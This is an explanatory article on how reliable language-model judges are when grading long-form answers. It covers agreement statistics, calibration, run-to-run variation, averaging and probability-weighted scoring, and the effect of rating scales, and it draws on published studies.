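# How reliable language models are as judges of long-form answers: rating scales, reference answers and calibration

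## What a model judge does and what makes its score reliable

A model judge is a large language model prompted to grade answers or choose between them. The answers may come from students, professionals or other language models. Judges matter most for long-form answers, such as essays, explanations and research reports, which run to a paragraph or more and have no single correct wording. Multiple-choice answers don't need a judge, because a short program can compare the chosen letter with the key.

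The practice of using language models as judges took shape in 2023. Developers comparing two chatbots could ask people which answers were better, which was slow and expensive, or use formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which score an answer by its similarity to a reference text. Those formulas work badly on open questions, where two good answers may share few words. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as the judge and called the approach "LLM-as-a-judge". Other groups were trying the same thing at about the same time, but Zheng and colleagues also compared GPT-4's judgments with people's. They wrote 80 two-part questions, known as MT-Bench, collected answers from six models, and had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on which of two answers was better. On the first part of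 the questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

By 2026, using language models as judges was routine. Li, Zhao and colleagues (*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026) describe it as the default way to evaluate tasks from translation to dialogue. Developers' handbooks such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) include ready-made prompts for it.

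### One grading call, start to finish

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question from the examples of Zheng and colleagues: what is the central dogma of molecular biology, what processes does it involve, and who named it? The chatbot answers that cells transcribe DNA into RNA and translate RNA into proteins, and it credits Francis Crick with the name.

To grade the answer, a program builds one long prompt. It starts with instructions, which in the 2023 template are to act as an impartial judge, to consider the helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail of the response, and to reply with a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10. The rating goes inside double square brackets so the program can find it. The question and the answer follow the instructions, with markers to show where the answer starts and stops. The judge might write that the answer is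 accurate and covers all three parts but gives little detail on how translation works, then finish with an 8, which the program stores. One reason to ask for the explanation first is that a language model produces its text in order, so the explanation can influence the rating. The program sends the next answer to the judge in a new prompt that includes nothing from this one.

Two further items are optional. A reference answer, or gold answer, is an answer that the judge receives as the standard of correctness. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points for each, such as two points for naming both processes and one for Crick. The 2026 handbook's template differs little from the 2023 template. It has the judge reason step by step and then give a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and it recommends a reference answer for factual tasks where the judge's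 knowledge may be unreliable.

Scoring one answer alone, as here, is pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In listwise judging, it ranks several answers at once. Pairwise judging suits answers that differ subtly, but the number of comparisons grows quickly, with ten answers making 45 pairs. Pointwise judging needs only one call per answer, though Zheng and colleagues expected its scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changed.

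In their survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn against treating scores, pairwise verdicts and rankings as interchangeable, even though scores can be sorted into a ranking and so can enough pairwise verdicts. An answer that scores 5 on its own may lose a direct comparison with one that scores 4. A judge may also prefer the first of three answers to the second, and the second to the third, without preferring the first to the third.

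The explanations also need some caution, because a plausible one is weak evidence that the verdict is sound. For the question about the central dogma, Zheng and colleagues asked three judges to compare the answer with a padded copy that repeated the two processes in different words. All three gave fluent reasons for their choices, but GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 chose the padded copy and praised its detail. GPT-4 chose the original and pointed out the repetition.

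### Four different questions about a score

A judge can be reliable in four senses. Self-consistency means that the judge gives the same score when it grades an answer again, and is called intrarater reliability when the rater is a person. Interrater reliability means that another judge would give that score too. The other two senses compare the judge with experts. It may rank answers in the same order as they do, or it may give the same scores, which is called absolute agreement.

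A judge can do well on one of these measures and fail on the rest. A judge that gives every answer a 7 is perfectly self-consistent but useless. Two judges that both favor padded answers will agree with each other. Only a comparison with experts gives evidence of validity, which is how well a score reflects the quality its user wants to measure. Even then, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) caution in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* that people and models may appear to agree only because they share a bias.

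The kind of reliability that matters depends on how the scores are used. A developer choosing the better of two chatbots mostly needs the judge to rank them correctly. A university that passes or fails students on the score also needs the score itself to be accurate.

### What the agreement statistics measure

Two raters mark the same three answers out of 100. Rater A gives 60, 70 and 80, and Rater B gives 40, 50 and 60. Their correlation is 1. The usual (Pearson) correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and the Spearman version uses only the ranks. Neither changes if one rater takes 20 points off every score. But with a pass mark of 65, A passes two of the answers and B passes none, so they agree only that the weakest answer fails. If A represents the standard, B's tendency to score below it is called severity.

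Cohen's kappa is for categories such as pass and fail. It starts from the share of cases on which two raters agree and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians label 20 fetal heart traces normal or abnormal. One calls 30% abnormal and the other 45%, and they agree on 85%. Two people labelling at random at those rates would agree on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55, or 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. For raters A and B at the pass mark of 65, observed agreement and chance agreement are both one in three, so kappa is 0.

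The same correction for chance lowers GPT-4's 85% agreement with human voters. With only two options and no ties, random choices would agree half the time, so 85% becomes 0.70 and the 81% agreement between human voters becomes 0.62. GPT-4 still agrees with human voters about as well as they agree with each other, but both corrected figures are further from perfect agreement.

Plain kappa treats all disagreements equally, whether two scores differ by one point or by many. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight, usually in proportion to the distance between the scores or its square. With squared weights, a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. Krippendorff's alpha can also weight disagreements by size, and it works for any number of raters, for categories or numbers, and for data with missing scores. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff,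 2011) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For raters A and B, the average squared difference between their scores for the same answer is 400, and the average across all pairs of the six scores is also 400. Alpha is therefore 0, even though A and B rank the answers identically.

The statistic that recurs most in work on scores is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It splits the variation in a set of scores into parts and asks how much of it comes from real differences between the answers. In the notation of ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, the absolute-agreement form for a single rater is ICC(A,1):

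ICC(A,1) = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + residual variance)

The residual is the variation left after accounting for each answer's overall quality and each rater's overall severity. In the example, the three answers average 50, 60 and 70 across the two raters, giving a variance of 100. The raters average 70 and 50, giving a variance of 200. The residual is zero because B scores every answer exactly 20 points below A. The ICC is 100 / (100 + 200 + 0), or 0.33.

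Leaving the rater term out of the formula gives the "consistency" form of the ICC, which is 1 here. Koo and Li (2016) explain in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* that consistency measures how closely one rater's score matches the other's plus a constant, while absolute agreement measures how closely the two scores match. An ICC reported without its form is therefore hard to interpret. Another version, for the average of several raters, divides the rater and residual terms by the number of raters.

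| Statistic | Raters A and B |
|---|---|
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 1.00 |
| Consistency ICC, single rater | 1.00 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC, average of both raters | 0.50 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC, single rater | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa on the scores, squared weights | 0.25 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, numerical scale | 0.00 |
| Cohen's kappa, pass or fail at 65 | 0.00 |

As a rule of thumb, Koo and Li call an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. They recommend using at least 30 varied items and three raters, and they apply the labels to the ICC's confidence interval, not to the single estimate. They also say there is no standard value for acceptable reliability, which makes sense because the ICC depends on how much the answers differ. If A had given 20, 60 and 100 and B had given 0, 40 and 80, B would be just as severe as before, but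 the ICC would be 0.89.

In their grading-scale study, Li and colleagues compared the average score of six model judges with the average score of twelve graduate students. When the task was to score the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, the two averages differed by an average of 10.2% of the scale, and the ICC was 0.91. On MT-Bench the average gap was smaller, at 8.5%, but the ICC was only 0.52. A small average gap doesn't make scores reliable if the answers themselves differ by no more than that. Reporting the gap beside the ICC, as the study does, lets a reader check whether this is the case.

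### Two meanings of calibration

If rater A is a panel of experts and rater B is a model judge, the judge ranks the answers correctly but its scores are poorly calibrated. Score calibration is how closely a judge's use of the scale matches the standard that human raters apply. Adding 20 points to each of the judge's scores would correct them in this simple example. In practice, evaluators have to work out the correction using anchors, which are answers with an agreed human score that fix what points on the scale mean.

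Confidence calibration, by contrast, is the match between a judge's stated certainty and how often it is right. If a judge states 90% certainty for each of 100 pairwise verdicts, it is well calibrated if about 90 are correct and overconfident if only 70 are. A judge might place its scores well but be far too sure of them, or score too severely but attach suitably low certainty to its scores, so evidence about one kind of calibration is not evidence about the other.

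### Why long answers are harder to grade

Model judges agree with each other much less when answers are open-ended. In the same study by Li and colleagues, the panel of six model judges had an ICC of 0.97 on sentence similarity, 0.63 on MT-Bench and 0.57 on summaries of news articles. The twelve human raters reached 0.90 on MT-Bench and 0.93 on the summaries. Part of the difference may come from panel size, since an average over twelve raters is steadier than one over six, but human reliability barely fell on summaries, while model reliability fell sharply.

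One difficulty is that the judge has to give a single score to a research report that may contain dozens of claims. Li and colleagues found that where models and people disagreed most, the score typically depended on a few very specific elements, such as a single factual claim, and a judge that missed it had little other evidence to use. Agreement was better where several parts of the text supported the same score. So length alone may not make an answer hard to grade. A long answer that is good or bad throughout could be fairly easy, but a report with forty sound statements and one false one that ruins its conclusion is hard.

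Quality also has several dimensions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their single score mixes accuracy, relevance and creativity, so two answers can both earn a 7 for different reasons, and two raters who notice the same faults can still disagree about how much each should lower the score. A judge is also not equally good on every dimension. Bavaresco and colleagues ran 11 models on 20 sets of human-rated texts and found that every model's ratings of how engaging a text was correlated poorly with people's ratings, and that no model was best on all properties. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the rank correlation with human grades ranged from 0.17 on one set of Chinese-to-English translations to 0.82 on the reasoning steps of school mathematics problems. Rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, so even 0.82 doesn't show whether GPT-4o gave the same scores as people.

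A long answer can be good in more than one way. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan. Both covered bowing, business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining. One also covered dress and a few phrases of Japanese, while the other covered behavior in meetings and the indirect style of conversation. GPT-4 chose whichever answer came first in the prompt, and its written explanation each time described that answer as more detailed and broader.

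## Running the judge several times on the same answer

A judge can change its verdict between runs even when the prompt is identical, including the order of the answers. Grading each answer only once hides this, because an 8 that the judge would give every time looks the same as an 8 that would have been a 6 on the next run.

### How one prompt leads to different scores

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software running it picks one. When the judge reaches the score, most of the probability falls on numbers. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports these probabilities for a judge scoring a chatbot's travel post about Hawaii from 1 to 5. A score of 3 had a probability of 62%, a 4 had 38%, and the other scores had almost none. If the software picks at random according to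 these probabilities, two runs will give the same score only 53% of the time.

A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature T above 0, it raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

adjusted probability = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

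At temperature 0.5, the probability of a 3 in the Hawaii example rises to 73%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), so the score would be 3 every time.

Chance also affects the explanation, which most judge prompts ask for before the score. The probability of each score depends on that explanation. For the answer about the central dogma of molecular biology, the explanation in one run might focus on the thin account of translation, which makes a 7 likely. In another run it might start with the coverage of all three parts as a strength, which makes an 8 or 9 likely. The two runs would then differ even if the software took the most probable number at the end of each. Runs with longer explanations have more places to diverge.

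### Why temperature 0 doesn't remove all the variation

Judges are more consistent at lower temperatures. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored each of 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The scores measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The standard deviation of an answer's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. Ranking the answers by their average score worked about equally well at all three temperatures, but the ranking was easy because the answers came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy. According to the summary of earlier studies in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), judges repeat a verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

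*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) seems to show the opposite. It reports that a DeepSeek model's average error on structured questions hardly changed between temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Without a solution to mark from, for example, the error stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 as a fraction of the marks. But this is an average over 1,151 items, so individual marks could have gone up and down between runs without changing it.

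Greedy decoding can produce different text from the same prompt, although in principle it shouldn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to arithmetic. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding, while subtracting first gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. The post shows that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, a common explanation, plays no part when a model generates text. The same batch of requests gives the same results each time, but users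 can't control which other requests share their batch.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these tiny differences change the text only when two tokens are almost equally probable. But one changed token can alter the rest of the judgment, because everything the judge writes afterward depends on it. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a small open model, Qwen3-8B, answered one fixed prompt with greedy decoding in five batch settings. In a batch of eight, the output differed from the solo run at the 58th token, while in the other three batches it matched throughout. Batching can therefore change an output, but one prompt isn't enough to estimate how often.

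*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy outputs also change with the type and number of chips, and that models trained to reason at length vary more. It found that 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminates the variation. Thinking Machines describes ways to make the order of the sums independent of batch size. People who run a judge on their own machines can use either method, but people who use one through a company's servers usually can't.

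### How often judges repeat themselves

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models as judges three times each, with the same prompts and a temperature of 0.6. On MT-Bench, the judges had to choose the better of two conversations or declare a tie. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement across the three runs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of items, compared with the 11% expected from random guessing. A user who ran it once would still often have received a verdict that another run would contradict.

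The same judges were more consistent on some summarization tasks. When they decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its article, the alphas were 0.326, 0.628 and 0.788. Adding ten labeled examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning, or doing both changed these alphas by no more than 0.015. When the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 gave consistent scores for coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges had low alphas for fluency. The low fluency alphas may partly reflect a lack of variety, since alpha falls when most summaries deserve about the same score. Even so, a judge's self-consistency varies by task and criterion.

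It is hard to say whether people would be more consistent, because MT-Bench has no data from the same people rating the same conversations twice. Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated an alpha of 0.478 between different human raters on the benchmark, which is lower than Qwen 3's agreement with itself. But this isn't a fair comparison, since two people can disagree because they value different things, which can't explain a judge's disagreement with itself.

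Averages can also hide a few very unstable items among many stable ones. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the most common verdict for that pair. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but about a quarter of the pairs exceeded 20%. One pair reached 56%, which is possible because ties counted as a third outcome. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, which makes this a hard test. The order of the two answers also changed at random between runs, so some of the disagreement may come from a preference for whichever answer came first. Disagreement was less common at temperature 0 but still occurred.

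Scores for single answers show similar variation. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) used 12 judges to rate answers to 5,000 prompts, drawing ten ratings for each answer at temperature 0.7. They then measured how often a rating matched the most common of the ten. The rate was 70% to 80% for the most consistent judges and only 40% to 50% for the least consistent. Even a one-point change on the 1-to-10 scale can easily reverse the order of two answers, because the judges used little of the scale. Two of the stronger judges gave average scores between 7 and 8 even to the answers that GPT-4 had rejected in favor of another.

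A model can score an answer consistently across runs and still grade poorly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small, locally run models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Nine people also scored every answer and agreed closely with each other.

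| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Average error against the human mean, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average amount above the human mean, in points | 23.0 | 9.5 |
| Pearson correlation with the human mean | 0.275 | 0.340 |

The judge that repeated its judgments more often was also less accurate. Tiwari doesn't report the judges' temperature, and a temperature near 0 would be enough to explain the repetition. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, and averaged only 130 characters, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about judging essays or reports.

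### Small changes in averages, large changes in verdicts

Run-to-run variation partly cancels when a judge grades many answers. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that rerunning the judge unchanged moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts. A developer who needs only the overall score could reasonably ignore this variation, but a teacher grading individual students could not, because an error in one student's grade isn't corrected by an opposite error in another's.

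Even small variations in a judge's average scores matter when the systems being compared have similar scores. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared 39 language models on German public-sector tasks such as summarizing documents and answering questions. As a check, the judge, GPT-4o mini, graded 200 outputs per task ten times, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed, a number meant to make random choices repeatable. The average scores still varied, with 95% confidence intervals between 0.009 and 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on which quality the judge was grading.

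Those widths are about as large as the gaps between neighboring models in the ranking. The 39 summarization scores run from 0.46 to 0.78, so neighbors differ by about 0.008 on average. For question answering, the average gap is about 0.006. The comparison is rough because the task scores also include measures that don't use a judge. Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading the rankings as broad tiers, which seems right, since a model in tenth place could well have come ninth or eleventh on another run of the judge.

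They also compared GPT-4o mini with two judges from other companies. The spread between the three judges' scores for the same output was two to four times the spread between repeated runs of GPT-4o mini. Rerunning one judge would therefore have addressed only the smaller source of variation. The judges also ranked the outputs differently, which a difference in severity alone would not explain.

### What averaging several runs can fix

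The usual remedy for random variation is to run the judge k times on each answer and take the mean. If the runs are independent, their errors partly cancel, and the reliability of the mean is

reliability of a mean of k runs = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between runs / k)

This has the same form as the intraclass correlation, with runs of one judge in place of different raters. The variance between runs is how much the judge's scores for the same answer vary. To estimate it, an evaluator can have the judge grade a sample of answers several times, calculate the variance of each answer's scores and average these variances.

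Suppose scores are out of 100, the variance between answers is 100 and the variance between runs is 50. One run has a reliability of 100 / (100 + 50), or 0.67. Five runs have a reliability of 100 / (100 + 10), or 0.91. Most of the gain comes from the first few runs. Three runs reach 0.86, and going from five to ten adds only about 0.04. If the variance between answers were 25, one run would have a reliability of 0.33 and five would reach only 0.71. Judges that give most answers similar scores therefore need more runs to tell them apart.

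If the judge also scores every answer 15 points too high, averaging more runs doesn't reduce that bias. The typical (root-mean-square) error falls from 16.6 points with one run to 15.3 with five, and it can never fall below 15. A constant error doesn't affect the result of the reliability formula, just as it doesn't affect a correlation.

Errors specific to an answer can be worse. If a judge misses the same false claim in a report on every run, that report's mean score will be stable but too high. The formula then counts this repeated mistake as a real difference between answers, which inflates the reliability estimate. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that repeated calls made essay scores more stable but not more accurate.

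Running the judge several times can improve accuracy when random variation causes a meaningful share of the errors. Haldar and Hockenmaier had judges check summaries for factual consistency and compared a single run, a majority vote over three runs, and one run with sampling turned off. The figures are percentages of correct labels, with consistent and inconsistent summaries given equal weight.

| Judge | One sampled run | Majority of three | Sampling off |
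|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Voting improved all three judges by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Turning off sampling (greedy decoding) lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is no more than the ordinary variation between sampled runs (standard deviations of 0.32 to 2.06 points). This is weak evidence for Haldar and Hockenmaier's conclusion that turning off sampling hurts accuracy. A safer reading is that greedy decoding makes a judge more repeatable with little or no loss of accuracy, but gives up the improvement from voting. Repeating a greedy run doesn't recover that improvement, because most of the repeats will give the same verdict.

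The number of runs needed depends on how close the decision is. For Yagubyan's closely matched pairs, a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability on average, and 15 runs for the least stable pairs. For scores, the reliability formula can be turned around. If R is the target reliability,

k = R / (1 − R) × variance between runs / variance between answers

In the example with variances of 100 and 50, a target of 0.9 gives 4.5, so five runs would be enough.

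A limited budget is sometimes better spent on grading new answers than on repeated runs. Suppose a developer can make 100 calls to the judge to estimate a chatbot's average score, with the same variances as before. Grading 100 different answers once gives an average with a variance of (100 + 50) / 100, or 1.5. Grading 20 answers five times each gives (100 + 10) / 20, or 5.5. Repeats average out only the variation between runs, while new answers also average out the variation between answers. Repeats make more sense when each answer's own score matters, as it does for a student, or when there are no more answers to grade.

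### Using the probabilities instead of sampling

If the variation comes from picking one number out of several probable ones, an evaluator can skip the pick and use the probabilities themselves. The probability-weighted score is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability:

weighted score = sum over all scores s of s × p(s)

Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% probability of scoring 4 and a 40% probability of scoring 5, and gives another answer 90% and 10%. Greedy decoding scores both answers 4. Weighting each score by its probability gives 4.4 and 4.1, so the first answer ranks higher. Averaging repeated samples at temperature 1 would approach the same values, but the weighted score takes only one call.

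The weighted score can still vary between runs if the judge writes an explanation first, because the probabilities depend on that explanation. Girrbach and colleagues avoid this by asking for the rating alone, which gives up any benefit of reasoning before grading. An evaluator who wants both reasoning and a more stable score could average the weighted scores from several explanations.

TrustJudge has the judge score answers on a finer scale, out of 100, then weights the possible scores by probability and converts the result back to the original scale. Wang and colleagues designed it mainly to reduce conflicts between a judge's scores and its direct comparisons. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, scores and comparisons conflicted for 23.3% of pairs under ordinary scoring and 14.9% under TrustJudge. An approach modeled on G-Eval, an earlier method that also weights scores by probability, reached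 15.8%, so most of the improvement comes from using the probabilities.

For pairwise judging, TrustJudge adds up the probabilities of each verdict over both orders of the answers. Suppose answer X has a 50% chance of winning and answer Y has 30% when X comes first, and X has 35% and Y has 45% when Y comes first. A judge that takes the most likely verdict each time picks X once and Y once, which the standard method records as a tie. TrustJudge totals 85 for X and 75 for Y, so X wins. This method reduced the share of five-answer sets containing a contradiction, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, from 15.2% to 4.4%.

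Some of this improvement follows from having fewer ties. Wang and colleagues count a conflict when two answers have equal scores but one wins the comparison, and a contradiction when A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C don't tie. A method that rarely produces ties will rarely produce these conflicts or contradictions, whether or not its preferences are correct. Agreement with verdicts that people had checked is a better test. Pairwise agreement rose less for the strongest judge, Llama 3.1 70B (from 80.4% to 81.6%), than for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B (from 72.1% to 78.9%). None of these results measures how much a TrustJudge score changes between runs.

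Girrbach and colleagues compared weighted scores with ordinary whole-number scores from 1 to 10 on a wide range of benchmarks. In each table cell, the first number is for ordinary scores and the second is for weighted ones. The last column compares each judge's ranking of answers from 22 models with a ranking by GPT-5 mini, which is another model rather than a human standard.

| Judge | Preferred answer scored higher | Correlation with reference ratings | Rank correlation with GPT-5 mini |
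|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% → 80% | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.38 → 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% → 80% | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.45 |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% → 82% | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.40 → 0.48 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% → 64% | 0.53 → 0.29 | 0.40 → −0.15 |

For the first three judges, weighting helped rank answers but barely changed the correlation with reference ratings, which makes sense if its main benefit is to break ties. It made every result worse for Qwen3 14B. Prometheus, a model trained for judging, failed completely because it didn't follow the instruction to give only a rating. An evaluator therefore has to test the method on the particular judge they plan to use.

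Girrbach and colleagues also tried two other ways of using information inside the model. In the first, they asked the model whether the answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. This ordered pairs fairly well, but the probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, so they matched graded ratings less closely. The second used a probe, a small formula trained to predict quality from the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing the text. With a probe, Qwen3 14B put the preferred answer first 78% of the time, compared with 64% with weighted scores.

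These methods need more access to the model than ordinary judging does. Weighted scores and the "yes" method need the model's token probabilities, which some providers don't return. Wang and colleagues used the 20 most probable tokens at each step, which can't cover every score on a 100-point scale, although the missing scores have little weight when most of the probability is on a few scores. Probes need the model's activations, so they are practical mainly for models that an evaluator can run directly. They must also be trained on examples of better and worse answers.

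Girrbach and colleagues describe their scores as deterministic for a fixed input, but this holds only if the hardware produces the same results on every run. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) argues for measuring variation in token probabilities as well as in the final text, since the probabilities can shift between runs without changing any word. Weighted scores are more robust to small shifts than greedy decoding. If the probability of a 4 falls from 50.1% to 49.9% and the rest is on 5, the greedy score rises from 4 to 5, while the weighted score rises by 0.002.

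An evaluator who can't see the probabilities can estimate a weighted score by sampling at temperature 1 and averaging the results, but this takes many calls. The judge would have to grade the answers with weighted scores of 4.4 and 4.1 about 15 times each before the expected gap between them reached twice its standard error.

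## Choosing the rating scale

A judge that gives an essay 4 out of 5 will often not give it 80 out of 100. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini grade the same 555 pieces of writing on several scales. Its scores averaged 89.9% of the maximum on a scale from 0 to 5, but 85.9% on a scale from 0 to 100.

To compare scores from different scales, evaluators usually convert (normalize) each one to its position between the ends of its scale:

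position = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Scores from different rating scales can be converted to a common range from 0 to 1. A 4 becomes 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 5 but 0.75 on a scale from 1 to 5, because the second scale starts at 1. The converted scores are comparable only if changing the scale changes nothing else about how the judge grades.

### How far scores move when the scale changes

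Kim and colleagues tested 13 rating ranges. Some were ordinary, such as 0 to 10, and others were deliberately awkward, such as 0.74 to 1.48. They gave the judge the same question, answer and instructions each time. The judge returned only a number, and the prompt didn't describe what any of the numbers meant. They then rescaled every score to run from 0 to 100 and compared it with the same answer's rescaled score from the 0-to-5 range. Across the other 12 ranges and six benchmarks, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20.

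Scores changed more often on tasks that call for judgment. On four mathematics, science and programming benchmarks with checkable answers, an average of 11.8% of scores changed by more than 10 points. On four other benchmarks, the average was 19.9%. Three of these are close to long-form grading: WritingBench, which consists of writing tasks (20.7%), WildBench, which consists of real user requests (23.1%), and Arena-Hard (9.9%). The figure for Arena-Hard may be low because its scores had little room to change, since those given on the 0-to-5 scale averaged 97.4 when converted to a 100-point scale. GPT-5 mini also graded its own answers, and models tend to overrate their own text, so its scores may be unusually high on all the benchmarks.

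The WritingBench results show how much scores depend on the scale's range. The last two columns give the share of scores that moved from their position on the 0-to-5 scale.

| Range | Average position | Moved by more than 10 | Moved by more than 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 89.9 | – | – |
| 0 to 10 | 84.5 | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| 0 to 100 | 85.9 | 14.1% | 3.8% |
| 0 to 1 | 86.0 | 18.7% | 6.7% |
| −5 to 5 | 91.4 | 14.1% | 4.3% |
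| 0.3 to 0.7 | 79.6 | 38.4% | 13.0% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 79.9 | 42.7% | 15.5% |

The rows for ordinary scales are the most useful for planning, since few people would grade essays from 0.74 to 1.48. These rows understate some of the change because they count only scores that moved by more than 10 points. An answer that falls from 5 out of 5 to 9 out of 10 has moved by exactly 10, so it isn't counted. This probably explains how the average on the 0-to-10 scale could drop by 5.4 points when so few scores moved by more than 10. However, some scores would have moved on a second run with the same scale.

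These shifts may not affect a ranking. Kim and colleagues used six of the ranges to score eight answer-writing models on Arena-Hard and a mathematics benchmark. The 0.74-to-1.48 range lowered the average Arena-Hard score by 9.8 points, but the eight models stayed in the same order on both benchmarks. A developer would still have chosen the same model as the best of the eight, although more answers would have fallen below a fixed pass mark.

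The size of the effect also depends on the judge. On science and mathematics questions, switching the scale from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 moved 5.3% of scores by more than 10 points for Qwen3.7-Plus and 12.7% for GPT-5.4. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, it moved 99.1%. Stronger judges were generally steadier, but size alone did not ensure steady scores, since 94.0% of Llama 3.1 70B's scores moved by more than 10 points. The language of the grading instructions also mattered. When GPT-5 mini was given them in Korean instead of English, the average share of Arena-Hard scores that moved by more than 10 points rose from about 10% to 16%.

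In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models score 11,700 short texts on scales with 3, 5, 11 or 21 points. Some scales allowed fractions and others only whole numbers, and some had negative numbers below a midpoint of 0. Changing one of these features at a time moved scores by about a tenth of the scale on average and put about 20% of texts in a different third of it. The texts were sentences from news articles, film reviews and online comments, not long-form answers, and the models scored them for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity.

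When the number of points on a scale changes, some scores move because of rounding. On a range from 0 to 1, a three-point scale with whole numbers has only the positions 0, 0.5 and 1, so a text that belongs at 0.3 has to move by at least 0.2. Scores moved by an average of 0.128 on whole-number scales and 0.068 on scales that allowed fractions. Because fractions avoid this rounding, 0.068 is the better estimate of how much the models' use of the scale changed.

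In their grading-scale study, Li and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with itself across scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Averaged over six judges, the absolute-agreement ICC was about 0.95 for the toxicity of short texts but 0.74 on MT-Bench. Individual judges' ICCs on MT-Bench ranged from 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.48 for Mistral 7B, the smallest of the six. The judges ran at temperature 1, so variation between runs must explain some of the disagreement, and perhaps much of it for Mistral.

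### Which scale comes closest to human scores

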